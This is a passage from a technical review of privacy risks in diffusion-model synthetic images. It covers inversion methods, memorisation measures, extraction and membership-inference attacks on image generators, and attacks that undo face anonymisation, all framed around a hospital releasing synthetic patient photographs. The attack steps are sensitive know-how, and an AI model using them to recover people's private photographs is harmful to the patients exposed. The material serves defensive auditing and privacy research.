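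DDIM inversion adds little error without guidance. *EDICT* (Wallace, Gokul and Naik, 2022) inverted and regenerated 5,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes with Stable Diffusion 1.4. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the encoder and decoder alone gave a mean squared error of 0.015, the least that any method working on the compressed image could achieve. DDIM inversion without captions gave 0.030 with 50 steps and 0.019 with 1,000.

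With captions and full guidance, the error rose to 0.42 with 50 steps and 0.51 with 1,000, so smaller steps did not help. The cause is guidance, which at Stable Diffusion's default scale of s = 7.5 multiplies the prediction with the caption by 7.5 and subtracts 6.5 times the prediction without it. The errors in the two predictions are multiplied by the same factors, and they cancel only if they are nearly the same. Wallace and colleagues found that each prediction changed little from one step to the next, as DDIM inversion assumes, but the difference between them, which guidance magnifies, changed direction sharply at high noise levels.

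### Repairs for guided generation

Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, correct the errors of DDIM inversion after it has run. They invert the photograph at s = 1, where the errors are small, and keep every intermediate z_t as a reference path. Then they run the sampler at s = 7.5. At each step, an optimiser adjusts the embedding of the empty prompt, which the generator uses for its unconditional prediction, until the result is close to the reference path. The weights and caption stay fixed. About 250 small updates, which took a minute on one graphics processor, gave a high-quality copy, and 500 brought it close to the limit set by the encoder and decoder.

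The method reconstructed the photographs just as well when each was paired with a random caption from the dataset. The noise and the adjusted embeddings can therefore hold all the detail, so a hospital that stored them would gain no protection by deleting the caption.

*Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) skips the optimisation by using the caption's own embedding in place of the adjusted one. The guided prediction is then s times the caption's prediction minus (s − 1) times the same prediction, so guidance cancels out and the sampler retraces the path on which DDIM inversion was accurate.

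EDICT removes the approximation altogether. It carries two copies of the noisy image, x and y, and uses each to update the other:

x_{t−1} = a_t · x_t + b_t · ε_θ(y_t, t)

y_{t−1} = a_t · y_t + b_t · ε_θ(x_{t−1}, t)

Here a_t and b_t are fixed numbers from the noise schedule. To go backwards, we start with x_{t−1} and y_{t−1}. We compute the noise prediction at x_{t−1}, which gives y_t, and then the prediction at y_t, which gives x_t, so no step requires a guess. An extra reversible step averages the copies slightly to stop them drifting apart. The method takes twice as long as DDIM, but its error was 0.015 with or without guidance, the same as for the encoder and decoder alone. It recovered faces, thin objects and text that DDIM inversion often lost, so a tattoo and perhaps the writing on a ruler would survive too.

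### Recording the noise instead of solving for it

The original diffusion sampler adds fresh noise at every step, so reproducing an image requires both the starting noise and the noise added at each step. Huberman-Spiegelglas, Kulikov and Michaeli (2024), in *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space*, compute all of this noise without any search. They make a sequence of noisy copies of the image, adding noise separately for each level. For each pair of neighbouring copies, they compute the step that the sampler would take without fresh noise, subtract it from the step that leads to the less noisy copy, and store the difference. If the sampler uses the stored differences in place of random noise, it rebuilds the image to machine precision.

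The stored noise maps have larger values than random noise, and consecutive maps tend to point in opposite directions. When the researchers shifted all the maps sideways by up to 16 pixels, the picture kept its structure, but the same shift to the ordinary noise behind a generated picture destroyed its structure. In their words, the method "imprints" the image on the noise. A hospital that stored these noise maps would be storing the photograph many times over, since each map is as large as the image.

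*Multi-History-Step SDE Inversion for Image Editing with Superior Regional Awareness* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to faster samplers that reuse predictions from earlier steps. This method also reconstructs the photograph exactly, up to rounding. The researchers also found that the stored noise varies more than ordinary noise, partly because it carries information about the source image.

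A perfect reconstruction by this method is not evidence that the photograph was in the training set. The arithmetic works for any photograph, even with a poor generator, because the stored noise corrects the network's errors.

### Rectified flows

Newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev use rectified flows, in which the network predicts a velocity, the direction to move from noise towards the image. Inversion follows the velocity backwards and has the same problem as DDIM inversion, because each step needs the velocity at a point it has not yet reached. Using the velocity at the current point instead causes an error because the paths curve in practice. There would be no error if they were perfectly straight, since the velocity would be the same at both points.

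Recent methods reduce the error in different ways. RF-Solver and FireFlow use more accurate numerical steps. *Root-Selecting Fixed-Point Inversion for Rectified Flows via Trajectory Straightness* (2026) builds on the fixed-point approach, which guesses the next point, then repeatedly computes the velocity there and improves the guess. Its method favours the solution with the straightest path, and it reconstructed photographs better than RF-Solver, FireFlow and earlier fixed-point methods for the same amount of computing. *FlowOpt* (2025) treats the whole generation process as one function and adjusts its input over repeated runs.

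Two correction methods improve existing inversion without adding steps. *Free Lunch for Stabilizing Rectified Flow Inversion* (2026) raised RF-Solver's peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel accuracy) by 1.55 decibels, a reduction of about 30% in squared error. *SlerpFlow* (2026) corrects the path's angle at each step and did better than RF-Solver and FireFlow.

*On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026) reports that accuracy on FLUX improves with more steps. Eight steps took 2.5 seconds and left a visible difference of 0.125 on LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference on which 0 means identical. The difference fell to 0.050 with 16 steps and 0.020 with 32. The table converts the reported figures into a typical error per pixel value, as a share of the range from black to white.

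| Method | Generator | Reported figure | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder only | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Squared error 0.015 | 6% |
| DDIM inversion, no caption, 50 steps | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Squared error 0.030 | 9% |
| DDIM inversion, caption and full guidance, 50 steps | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Squared error 0.42 | 32% |
| EDICT, 50 steps | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Squared error 0.015 | 6% |
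| Flow inversion, 16 steps | FLUX | PSNR 33.7 dB | 2% |
| Flow inversion, 32 steps | FLUX | PSNR 38.2 dB | 1% |

The Stable Diffusion and FLUX rows come from different test images and different encoders, so the gap between them does not measure progress in inversion alone. Still, a few seconds of computing can turn a photograph into noise from which a current generator reproduces the photograph almost perfectly. The noise has as many numbers as the compressed image, so publishing it would amount to publishing the photograph.

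### Fitting a condition to an image

Condition inversion uses the same loss that trained the generator, but the computer freezes the weights and adjusts the conditioning vector c for one image:

c* = argmin_c E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

E averages over random noise and noise levels, as in training. The best vector is the one that most helps the network restore this photograph from a noisy copy.

*An Image is Worth One Word* (2022) introduced an early form called Textual Inversion. It learns a new "word" for Stable Diffusion's vocabulary, a single vector fitted to three to five pictures of the same object or style. A user can then include the word in prompts, for example to place a particular toy on a beach. Because one vector is fitted to several pictures, it tends to capture what they share and lose details specific to each.

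*Training on Thin Air* (Zhou, Sahak and Ba, 2023) fits a separate vector to every image in a training set, a method it calls Diffusion Inversion. It bypasses the text encoder and optimises the encoder's output directly, which gives the vector more freedom than any word could have. If a fitted vector filled all 77 positions that Stable Diffusion 1.4 reads, with 768 numbers in each, it would hold 59,136 numbers. The compressed version of a 128 by 128 pixel image holds only 1,024, so the vector's size would do little to keep detail out.

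To generate new training images, they started from different random noise and altered the vectors, either by adding noise, ĉ = c + λε, where λ sets the amount, or by blending the vectors of two images, ĉ = αc_1 + (1 − α)c_2. They also replaced the empty prompt in the guidance formula with the average of all the fitted vectors, because the empty prompt worked badly on images unlike those Stable Diffusion was trained on. As a result, every synthetic image draws mainly on one or two source images and very slightly on all the others.

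The results were strong for 2023, when many researchers doubted that synthetic images could replace real ones. On STL10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, a classifier scored 83.3% when trained on real images and 89.0% when trained on synthetic ones. On Imagenette, ten easy ImageNet classes, the score rose from 93.8% to 95.4%. Synthetic images did worse than real ones on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide (94.6% against 95.1%), and on the harder CIFAR-100 (74.4% against 77.9%). The researchers attributed the lower scores to the encoder, which loses much of the detail in such small images. To get the gains, they made 45 variants from each vector, and synthetic data overtook real data only when there was about three times as much of it.

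They also compared their method with retrieving similar public photographs from LAION-5B, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion. On STL10, retrieving 50 neighbours for each image gave 90.9%, compared with 88.7% from inversion. On three medical sets, retrieval never reached 30%, while inversion reached 67.5% on skin lesions, 82.1% on tissue slides and 93.7% on blood cells, though real images still did better. A developer who needs pictures of dogs and aeroplanes may therefore not need to invert private ones, but a hospital has no such public substitute for its images.

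### How close the variants come

The settings that gave the best classifiers altered the vectors only mildly, so they may do little to protect the source images. When the synthetic set was the same size as the real one, adding no noise worked best. For larger sets, the researchers recommend starting at λ = 0.2. The best blends took 10% to 15% from the second image, so at least 85% of each vector came from a single source image. Stronger blending damaged the images. At 40%, the share of synthetic images that looked like plausible members of the real set fell from 89% to 33%.

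These scores describe whole sets of images, not the distance between a variant and its own source. The best evidence on that distance comes from Mokady and colleagues, who fitted a text embedding to each of 100 photographs by the same objective. The reconstructions were poor when they fitted it with random noise, as in Diffusion Inversion, but about as accurate as those from null-text optimisation when they fitted it around the photograph's DDIM path. The vector thus seems to reproduce the photograph only when combined with its matching noise, and to give a related image without it. The test used a caption-trained model at its normal resolution, so it may understate what a vector can hold when a developer fits it for longer or to a smaller image.

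Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models*, ran a similar test on Stable Diffusion's own training images. They optimised all 75 free positions in the prompt, then generated images from ordinary random noise. For memorised photographs, the fitted prompts reproduced the training image. For ordinary training images, the results were somewhat fuzzy and captured only part of the content. How much of an image a fitted condition can recover therefore depends partly on what the model has memorised.

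A hospital should nevertheless treat a vector fitted to one patient's photograph as a compressed copy of that photograph. Anyone with the vector and the public generator can generate as many images as they like, without the noise or blending that the hospital used for its own release. Comparing these images also shows which features the vector carries from the photograph, because those features stay the same from one image to the next.

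### What inverting a published image returns

An adversary usually has the published synthetic image but not the conditioning vector or noise behind it. Inverting that image is easy, but the result describes the synthetic image, not the source image. If the hospital's generator moved a scar or invented a tattoo, an exact inversion will reproduce those changes. Inversion brings the adversary closer to the source image only if it can recover something the two images share.

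The real photograph and the published image may share the same noise. Suppose the hospital inverts the forearm photograph with one prompt and regenerates it from the same noise with another, to change the skin tone. An adversary who knows the generator, the sampler and both prompts can run the published image back to the noise with the second prompt, then run forwards with the first to reconstruct the photograph. With an exactly reversible sampler such as EDICT, the remaining errors come from the decoder, file compression and the lack of the second copy of the noisy image that EDICT keeps. This follows from the equations, not from an experiment, but it suggests that a deterministic edit is closer to an encoding of the photograph than to a new picture.

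If the hospital publishes 45 pictures generated from the same embedding vector, an adversary can fit a single vector to all of them, which averages out their random differences. The result approximates the hospital's vector and whatever that vector kept of the photograph, but it cannot restore details lost when the hospital fitted its vector to the photograph. The adversary can also undo any other known transformation between two pictures, such as a mirror flip.

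In image-to-image generation, the adversary does not know the fresh noise that the hospital mixed into the source image, so inverting the released image does not lead back to the source. Even an adversary who recovered the exact starting point would still face the ceiling on information calculated earlier. Stochastic inversion does no better, because infinitely many noise sequences produce the same image and the image does not reveal which one the hospital used. Attacks that recover the source image from released material therefore rely on more than inversion.

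### Inversion as a test for memorisation

Ma and colleagues test whether a generator has memorised a training image by asking how many different noises lead to it. Finding one such noise vector is not enough evidence, because exact inversion methods can find one for almost any picture. An ordinary picture should come from only a tiny region of the space of possible noise, so if a large share of random noises lead to the same training image, the generator has memorised it.

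Their method fits a whole distribution of noise to the image, a Gaussian with its own mean μ_i and variance σ_i² for each number. It looks for the distribution closest to ordinary noise whose every draw still makes the generator reproduce the image. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

score = ½ · Σ_i (μ_i² + σ_i² − log σ_i² − 1)

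In the ideal case, where every draw from the fitted distribution reproduces the image, a general property of this divergence implies that ordinary noise reproduces it with a probability of at least e^(−score). A score of zero would mean that ordinary noise always produces the image, and a score of 7 would mean that it does so at least once in about 1,100 random pictures on average.

The inversion balances two aims, reproducing the image and keeping the recovered noise close to ordinary noise. It halves the weight on the second aim whenever the reproduction stops improving and otherwise raises it slowly. It stops once a network trained to spot copied pictures classifies the results as copies. For text-to-image models, it searches for a prompt at the same time, so the auditor does not need the original caption.

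Ma and colleagues checked the score against a brute-force search. They generated a million images from a model trained on CIFAR-10, found 99 training images among them, and tested whether the score could separate those 99 from 1,000 other training images. It identified 89.9% of the memorised images at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 41.4% for the model's ordinary training loss. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it identified 84.2% of 76 known memorised images without their captions, and all of them with their original captions. That test had only 50 comparison images, so a 1% false positive rate means no false positives. Ma and colleagues suggest that the figure is lower without captions because some images are memorised even though their own captions don't trigger them, and a better prompt does.

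The test requires the model's weights and the photograph being tested, so it is more useful to a hospital checking its own generator before release than to an outsider. The results also depend on the model's capacity. According to the paper's supplement, the method could not invert more than half of the CIFAR-10 images with a network of 34 million parameters, but it inverted every face in two datasets with networks about nine times larger.

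The score measures how readily the generator reproduces a given face, so a low score does not prove that the photograph was in the training set. In the supplement's test on a model trained for many rounds on 6,000 faces, the generator could reproduce some faces it had never trained on almost exactly, and those faces scored lower than some it had trained on. Deciding whether a person's photograph was in the private data requires a separate membership test.

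## Leakage through the generator's weights

If a hospital generates its synthetic images from text prompts alone, photographs can't leak through the conditioning, but the photographs used to train the generator can still leak through its weights. How much leaks this way depends mostly on how many photographs the hospital trains on and for how long.

### Why the training loss rewards copying

A network with unlimited capacity would, as noted earlier, generate only its training images. The reason lies in its best possible predictions. For a noisy picture z_t, the prediction with the lowest average error is a weighted average of the training images x_i:

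ẑ_0 = Σ_i w_i · x_i, with w_i proportional to exp(−‖z_t − √ā_t · x_i‖² / (2(1 − ā_t)))

The weights add up to 1, and training images that resemble the noisy picture get larger ones. When the picture is almost pure noise, the weights are similar and the prediction is a blur of the whole dataset. As the noise falls, one image gets nearly all the weight. When 1 − ā_t = 0.5, for example, an image whose squared distance in the formula is 10 smaller than another's gets e^10, or about 22,000, times the weight. The sampler therefore ends on a single training image. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, compares such a model to a database.

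The formula also shows why some images are more exposed than others. An image that appears 100 times in the dataset contributes 100 terms to the sum, so the ideal model would generate it 100 times as often as an image that appears once. A caption restricts the sum to the training images with that caption. If only one photograph has the caption, the sum has one term, and the ideal model would return that photograph to anyone who typed the caption. Attempts to protect patients' privacy can also make captions distinctive. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) reports that traces of de-identification in the text prompts increase the risk of memorisation in chest X-ray generators.

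Unusual images are also more exposed, because a network has to store them almost individually. For example, *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* reports that a generator's synthetic tumours resembled training examples more closely than its synthetic healthy anatomy did. The researchers attribute this to the more distinctive shape and position of each tumour.

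### What keeps a real model from copying

*Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) finds that real networks can produce new images because their predictions deviate from the ideal. In a two-dimensional model simple enough to solve exactly, the ideal sampler converged to individual training points, while prediction errors smoothed its path and suppressed exact recall. In *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026), however, a standard model trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images still generated its training images, even though its predictions at low noise differed from the ideal ones.

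More data makes copying harder, because a network of fixed size cannot store everything. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains the shift from memorising to generalising by comparing the training loss of two simplified models, one that learns the overall pattern and one that stores some of the training images. Which has the lower loss depends on the network's capacity relative to the dataset. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) shows the shift in networks trained on between one and 100,000 face images. The network trained on one image essentially memorised it. At 1,000 images the shift was under way, and at 100,000 the network denoised unseen faces as well as the ones it had trained on.

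Memorisation also depends on how long the model trains. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) identifies two moments in training, one when the model starts to produce good images and a later one when it starts to memorise. The first does not depend on the size of the dataset, while the second comes later in direct proportion to it. By this rule, a hospital with 8,000 photographs could train eight times as long as one with 1,000 before memorisation began. Above a dataset size that depends on the model, memorisation never begins, however long training continues.

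A developer can in principle stop training in the gap between the two moments, but the usual quality scores do not show when to stop. Dar and colleagues tracked a generator of X-rays during training and found that its Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of image quality, stopped improving after about 33,000 steps, while the number of memorised X-rays kept rising. A developer who wants to stop in time therefore has to measure memorisation directly.

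### Extracting photographs from public generators

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues showed that an outsider could recover training images from generators that were already in wide use. Their attack on Stable Diffusion, which produced the Ann Graham Lotz portrait, had four steps:

1. They compared CLIP embeddings of the model's 160 million training images to find near-duplicates, and took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images.
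2. They used each caption as a prompt 500 times, which gave 175 million pictures.
3. They compared the 500 pictures from each caption with one another. Different starting noise normally produces different pictures, so they flagged a caption if at least ten of its pictures were nearly identical. To avoid false matches between pictures with the same plain background, they cut each picture into 16 tiles and compared the tiles that differed most.
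4. They checked the flagged pictures against the training images.

The researchers confirmed 94 extracted images under a strict distance rule and found another 13 near-copies by eye. In 58% of the extracted images, the main subject was a recognisable person. The attack could identify 50 of the images with no false alarms. Overall, it succeeded for only about one caption in 3,300, even though the researchers had chosen the captions most likely to work. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-copies in the training set.

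Duplication is less of a concern for a hospital, where most photographs appear once, so the researchers' results on unduplicated images are more relevant. They looked for images unlike anything else in the training set. From Imagen, a Google model with more than twice as many parameters as Stable Diffusion, they extracted 3 of the 500 most unusual images, each of which appeared only once in the training data. From Stable Diffusion they extracted none of 10,000. Imagen also leaked more duplicated images, with 23 extracted using 1,000 captions. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset.

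They also trained 16 small models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and generated about a million images. This time they compared the generated images directly with the training set and found matches for 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the set. Removing near-duplicates before training lowered the count only to 986.

Membership inference identified far more training images than extraction did. The attack measures the model's loss on a suspected image and compares it with the losses of shadow models, some trained on that image and some not. It works best at intermediate noise levels, because any network can restore an image with very little noise and none can restore one with a great deal. At noise level 100 of 1,000, the attack identified 71% of training images at a false positive rate of 1%. Averaging the loss over several draws of noise and over mirror images raised the true positive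 rate from 7% to 44% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A hospital that finds no copies of training images among its synthetic images therefore cannot conclude that its generator hides who was in the training set.

Nasr and colleagues compared diffusion models with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator that learns from a second network's attempts to tell its pictures from real ones. A GAN's generator never receives a training image as input, whereas a diffusion model is trained to restore training images. Among a million pictures from each model, two public diffusion models reproduced 232 and 301 CIFAR-10 images, while five GANs reproduced between 49 and 150. The best GAN and the best diffusion model had the same FID, a measure of image quality, so quality does not explain the difference between them. A diffusion model and a GAN the researchers trained had memorised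 244 of the same images, when about ten would be expected by chance, so some photographs are evidently at risk with either type of generator.

### Extraction without captions

The attack on Stable Diffusion relied on captions, but many medical generators accept no text. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how SIDE, a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2025, avoids the need for captions. The attacker generates images from the target model, computes their features with a public network, and sorts the images into clusters. The cluster numbers then serve as surrogate conditions, or made-up labels, that guide the target model towards particular groups of images.

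Like a caption, a surrogate label narrows the training images that the model is likely to draw on. The attacker needs neither the private dataset nor any description of it, so leaving out the text input makes extraction harder but does not prevent it.

### How much medical generators memorise

Dar and colleagues, who found that 68.7% of synthetic scans were copies, also found that the models had memorised an average of 37.2% of the real scans. They trained each model from scratch, without text or labels, and generated as many synthetic scans as there were real ones. The ranges in the table come from two software packages.

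| Scans | Training set | Real scans memorised | Synthetic scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary CT, small regions | 242 | 40.5–43.8% | 83.1–91.7% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 40.2–48.2% | 76.1–87.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 24.8–30.8% | 37.3–51.0% |
| X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

Their definition of a copy is looser than Nasr and colleagues' and includes rotated, mirrored or slightly altered versions. They trained a network to give such versions of a scan similar embeddings, then flagged any synthetic scan that was unusually close to a training scan. They set the threshold so that only 5% of training scans had an equally close match among real scans the generator had never seen, which makes a few false alarms inevitable. On X-rays that the generator had not trained on, the test wrongly counted 5.9% as memorised.

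That is far below 32.6%, and human checks support the main result. Two experts each examined 50 of the X-ray copies and each rejected only six. They judged most of the others to be copies with small structural differences, such as missing vessels. These differences may not protect the patient, since a scan without its smallest vessels may still be recognisable.

Increasing the number of X-rays from 5,000 to 20,000, with the same number of passes through the data, cut the memorised share from about 54% to 17.7%, but the number of memorised X-rays rose from about 2,700 to 3,500. A larger dataset therefore lowers the risk for each patient but may expose more patients in total.

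The comparison with other generators was less clear than on CIFAR-10. A GAN trained on the X-rays produced no real copies, and its images came close to the diffusion model's in quality. But on the three sets of 3D scans, a transformer-based generator memorised between 40.2% and 58.3% of the training data, more than the diffusion models did.

Studies of similar data differ on what share of the training set a model leaks. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models for Brain MRI* (2025) cites earlier medical work in which models leaked 59% of a small angiography dataset and 33% of a larger knee MRI dataset. Because there is no agreed definition of a copy, the exact percentages matter less than the fact that every estimate is high.

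### Generators fine-tuned on private images

A hospital that fine-tunes a public generator, unlike one that trains from scratch, starts with a model that can already produce images. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models* (Pang and Wang, 2023) tested whether an outsider who can only send prompts could still identify the private images used for fine-tuning. By default, the experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 100 captioned images for 500 passes.

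In one attack, the attacker starts with a suspected photograph and its caption, or generates a caption with a captioning model. The attacker enters the caption into the generator several times and measures how similar the generated pictures are to the photograph. A small classifier then uses these similarities to predict whether the photograph was in the generator's training data. The attacker trains this classifier on a shadow model fine-tuned on similar images.

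On face photographs, the attack identified 53% to 60% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, depending on what the attacker knew. Two earlier attacks of the same type did no better than guessing when the attacker could generate only a limited number of images. The sets were so small that a 1% false positive rate means about one false positive, so the percentages are rough.

The attack was considerably weaker with poorer captions or a larger training set. When the attacker used a captioning model that had not been adapted to the dataset, the AUC fell from 0.93 to about 0.6. AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing. On everyday photographs, an attacker who knew the captions but none of the other private images identified 38% of members at an FPR of 1% when there were 100 training images, and 9% when there were 200.

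An attacker who can fine-tune the model further may be able to increase the leakage. In *Shake to Leak*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2024) prompted Stable Diffusion 1.1 with the names of 40 celebrities, fine-tuned it on the pictures it produced, and then tried to extract training images. They extracted on average fewer than one image per celebrity before the fine-tuning and up to 15.8 afterwards, from 5,000 generated pictures for each name. Fine-tuning with LoRA alone gave 13.1, so limiting the fine-tuning to a small set of weights did not prevent the effect.

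Membership inference hardly improved, with the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate rising from 16.7% to 17.5%. The extracted images also came from the model's original training data, not from a later private dataset. Still, the experiment suggests that a hospital that publishes the weights should not treat its own extraction tests as an upper limit on leakage, because a recipient can alter the model before attacking it.

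An attacker may also want to know whether any photographs of a person, rather than one particular photograph, were in the training data. *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models* (Vora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) calls this identity inference. The attacker gathers several photographs of the person, hides parts of each face, adds noise and has the generator restore the faces, recording the errors for each photograph at many noise levels. The score is exp(−(σ + μ)), where μ is the average error and σ measures how much the errors vary. Low, steady errors therefore give a high score, which suggests that the generator was trained on photographs of that person.

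With eight photographs per person, the attack on a latent diffusion model was 92% accurate on Labeled Faces in the Wild (about 13,000 photographs) and 78% accurate on CelebA (about 203,000). The attacker needs the model's weights, and the researchers trained the generators from scratch. They give two conflicting accounts of whether the same person could appear in both the training data and the comparison group, and they do not report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The results are therefore weaker evidence than the accuracy suggests. Even so, the attack is relevant to hospitals because relatives and insurers are more likely to have an ordinary photograph of a patient than the one in the hospital's files.

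### Does a public starting model protect private images?

The best evidence that a large pretrained model can leak little is Liang and You's *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (2024). They tested leading membership attacks on models that had seen each training image only once, including a large version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 5.2 million comic images. The attacks performed much worse than in the studies that introduced them.

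Liang and You give two reasons for the attacks' earlier success. First, researchers often took members and non-members from different collections, so the attacks may have learned to tell the collections apart. In two such tests, a simple classifier using CLIP embeddings, with no access to the generator, correctly recognised at least 88% of members and 82% of non-members. Second, researchers trained small models for hundreds of passes over the data, which Liang and You consider unrealistic.

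Their objection to long training is fair for the models they had in mind, which are trained on billions of web images, but less fair for a hospital, which may well make hundreds of passes over a few thousand photographs. The table shows how measured leakage changes with dataset size and training length. Only rows from the same study are directly comparable.

| Study | Training images | Length of training | Measured leakage |
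|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and You, fine-tuned on comics | 5.2 million | 1 pass | Membership attacks much weaker than first reported |
| Pang and Wang, fine-tuned on everyday photographs | 100 | 500 passes | 38% of members identified at 1% FPR |
| Pang and Wang, fine-tuned on everyday photographs | 200 | 500 passes | 9% of members identified at 1% FPR |
| Dar and colleagues, X-rays from scratch | 20,000 | 3,000 passes | 17.7% of images memorised |
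| Dar and colleagues, X-rays from scratch | 20,000 | 100,000 steps | 5.7% of images memorised |

The two sides agree more than they seem to, because leakage falls when the dataset grows or the model sees each image fewer times. The value in the last row is low enough to be mostly or entirely false alarms, so even a model trained from scratch can leak little by this measure if training stops early. Fine-tuning may help mainly because a model that can already generate images needs fewer training passes to learn a new subject, but none of these studies tested that explanation directly.

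A hospital with 8,000 photographs has more images than the 1,000 or fewer in Pang and Wang's tests, but far fewer than the millions in Liang and You's. Knowing that its generator started from a public model is not enough to determine whether the generator will leak those photographs. Patients whose lesions appear in several photographs are also more exposed than others, because the model trains on those lesions more often in each pass through the data.

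## Attacks that work back from released material to the source images

Inverting a published synthetic image recovers only that image, so an adversary who wants the source photograph needs additional information, such as candidate photographs, many examples from the same generator, the embedding used to condition it, or the gradients from its training.

None of the studies below tests an attack that tries to reconstruct patients' photographs from a published set of training images conditioned on them. Attempts to undo face anonymisation come closest, because each released image there is also conditioned on a real photograph. An attack on distilled datasets resembles the hospital's situation in a different way, because the attacker has a whole synthetic training set.

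### Recovery and invention

Most recent reconstruction attacks use a diffusion model as a prior, meaning a source of knowledge about what real pictures look like. If x_t is a noisy picture and y is the material the adversary holds, Bayes' rule gives the direction in which the sampler should move:

∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The diffusion model supplies the prior term ∇ log p(x_t), which pulls the picture towards anything realistic. The term ∇ log p(y | x_t) pulls it towards pictures that would have produced the released material y. If y carries a lot of information about the source image, few realistic pictures fit it, and the sampler ends close to the source. If y carries little, almost any realistic picture fits, and the sampler produces a sharp, believable face that belongs to somebody else or to nobody. Older attacks had no such prior and produced noise or smears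 of colour when they failed, whereas a failed attack with a strong prior can still look successful.

Researchers check reconstructed faces with face-recognition networks, at a threshold that rarely matches two different people. These networks should differ from any used in the attack, because an optimiser can produce a face that matches on one network but not on others. Researchers can also run the attack without the released material to measure how well the prior scores alone, or replace the prior with one trained on unrelated pictures. If a generator trained only on bedrooms still helps to rebuild a face accurately, the information about that face must have come from the released material.

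An auditor can't use face recognition on a photograph of a forearm, and would instead need the comparison suggested earlier, with other photographs of the same disease on similar skin. A reconstruction that shows the patient's tattoo reveals something about the patient, but one that shows only the colour and outline of a typical melanoma may not.

### Matching a published image to its source

Origin identification is the task of finding, in a collection of real images, the one that a generator used to make a given synthetic image. An adversary who already has candidate photographs, such as an insurer with photographs from old claims or a relative with a few snapshots, could use it instead of reconstructing the source image. As with membership inference, a match would reveal the patient's diagnosis.

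The 458,920 synthetic skin images described earlier were much closer to their own references than to random photographs, which suggests that matching would often work. The adversary would mainly struggle to tell the source from the few photographs that look most like it. The information ceiling calculated earlier is well above what a match requires.

A hospital can run this attack on itself before release, because it knows which photograph produced which image. It would rank the private photographs in the same class by their similarity to each synthetic image and count how often the true source comes first. Random guessing among the 92 dermatofibroma photographs would succeed 1.1% of the time.

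A general-purpose similarity score may understate the risk. If the generator changes the background or the colouring, the true source can rank below other photographs that share the new background. An adversary who knows which generator the hospital used could run it on public photographs and train a network to match each output to its source, so the hospital's test should include a trained matcher.

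### Undoing face anonymisation

Face anonymisers change who a picture shows while keeping the pose, expression and background. *NullFace* (Kung, Varanka and colleagues, 2025) does this by noise inversion, recovering the noise behind a photograph with the exact stochastic method of Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues. It then computes the person's embedding with a face-recognition network and regenerates the face from the recovered noise, conditioned on that embedding multiplied by −1. On 4,852 celebrity portraits, another recognition network matched only 0.21% of the anonymised faces to their originals.

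To test whether an attacker could reverse the process, Kung and colleagues applied the negation again to the anonymised picture. Matches rose only from 0.08% to 0.31% on the celebrity portraits and from 0.11% to 0.35% on a second collection. They attribute the small increase to settings an attacker would not know, such as the guidance scale. But they published the settings they used, and anyone could try a range of others. The test shows that one simple attack fails, which is weak evidence that the faces are safe.

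The method is also proposed for doctors who want to share a picture of a treated cheek while disguising the rest of the face. In this use, the match rate on the celebrity portraits ranged from 0.5% to about 30%, depending on which parts of the face stayed visible. It was highest when the eyes and nose were both visible.

A stronger attack, *HYDRO* (Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues, 2026), trains a network on many pairs of original and anonymised faces to reconstruct the originals. If the anonymiser is public, an adversary can make these pairs by running it on any photographs. The researchers attacked five anonymisers that edit the face directly. Afterwards, recognition networks matched between 94% and 100% of the people, at a threshold that accepts 0.1% of strangers. Before the attack, one of the five, FIVA, had hidden identities about as well as any method tested. Its images evidently still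 contained identity information that the trained network could recover but the recognition networks could not detect.

The same method would apply to a hospital's synthetic images. An adversary would run the hospital's generator on public skin photographs, train a network to reconstruct each photograph from its synthetic version, and then apply the network to the hospital's published images. If the hospital made several synthetic images from each photograph, the network could take all of them as input.

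HYDRO is Rosberg and colleagues' own defence. It anonymises the face, adds a little noise, removes the noise with a single diffusion step and blends the result with the original photograph to restore hair and background. Write x_0 for the anonymised picture before the noise, ε_0 for the noise and x̂_0 for the denoised picture. Then

x_0 = x̂_0 + (σ_t/α_t) · (ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε_0)

where α_t and σ_t are the weights on the picture and the noise. Nobody can compute x_0 exactly without ε_0, which the hospital would throw away, and the researchers offer this as a strong foundation for the method's privacy.

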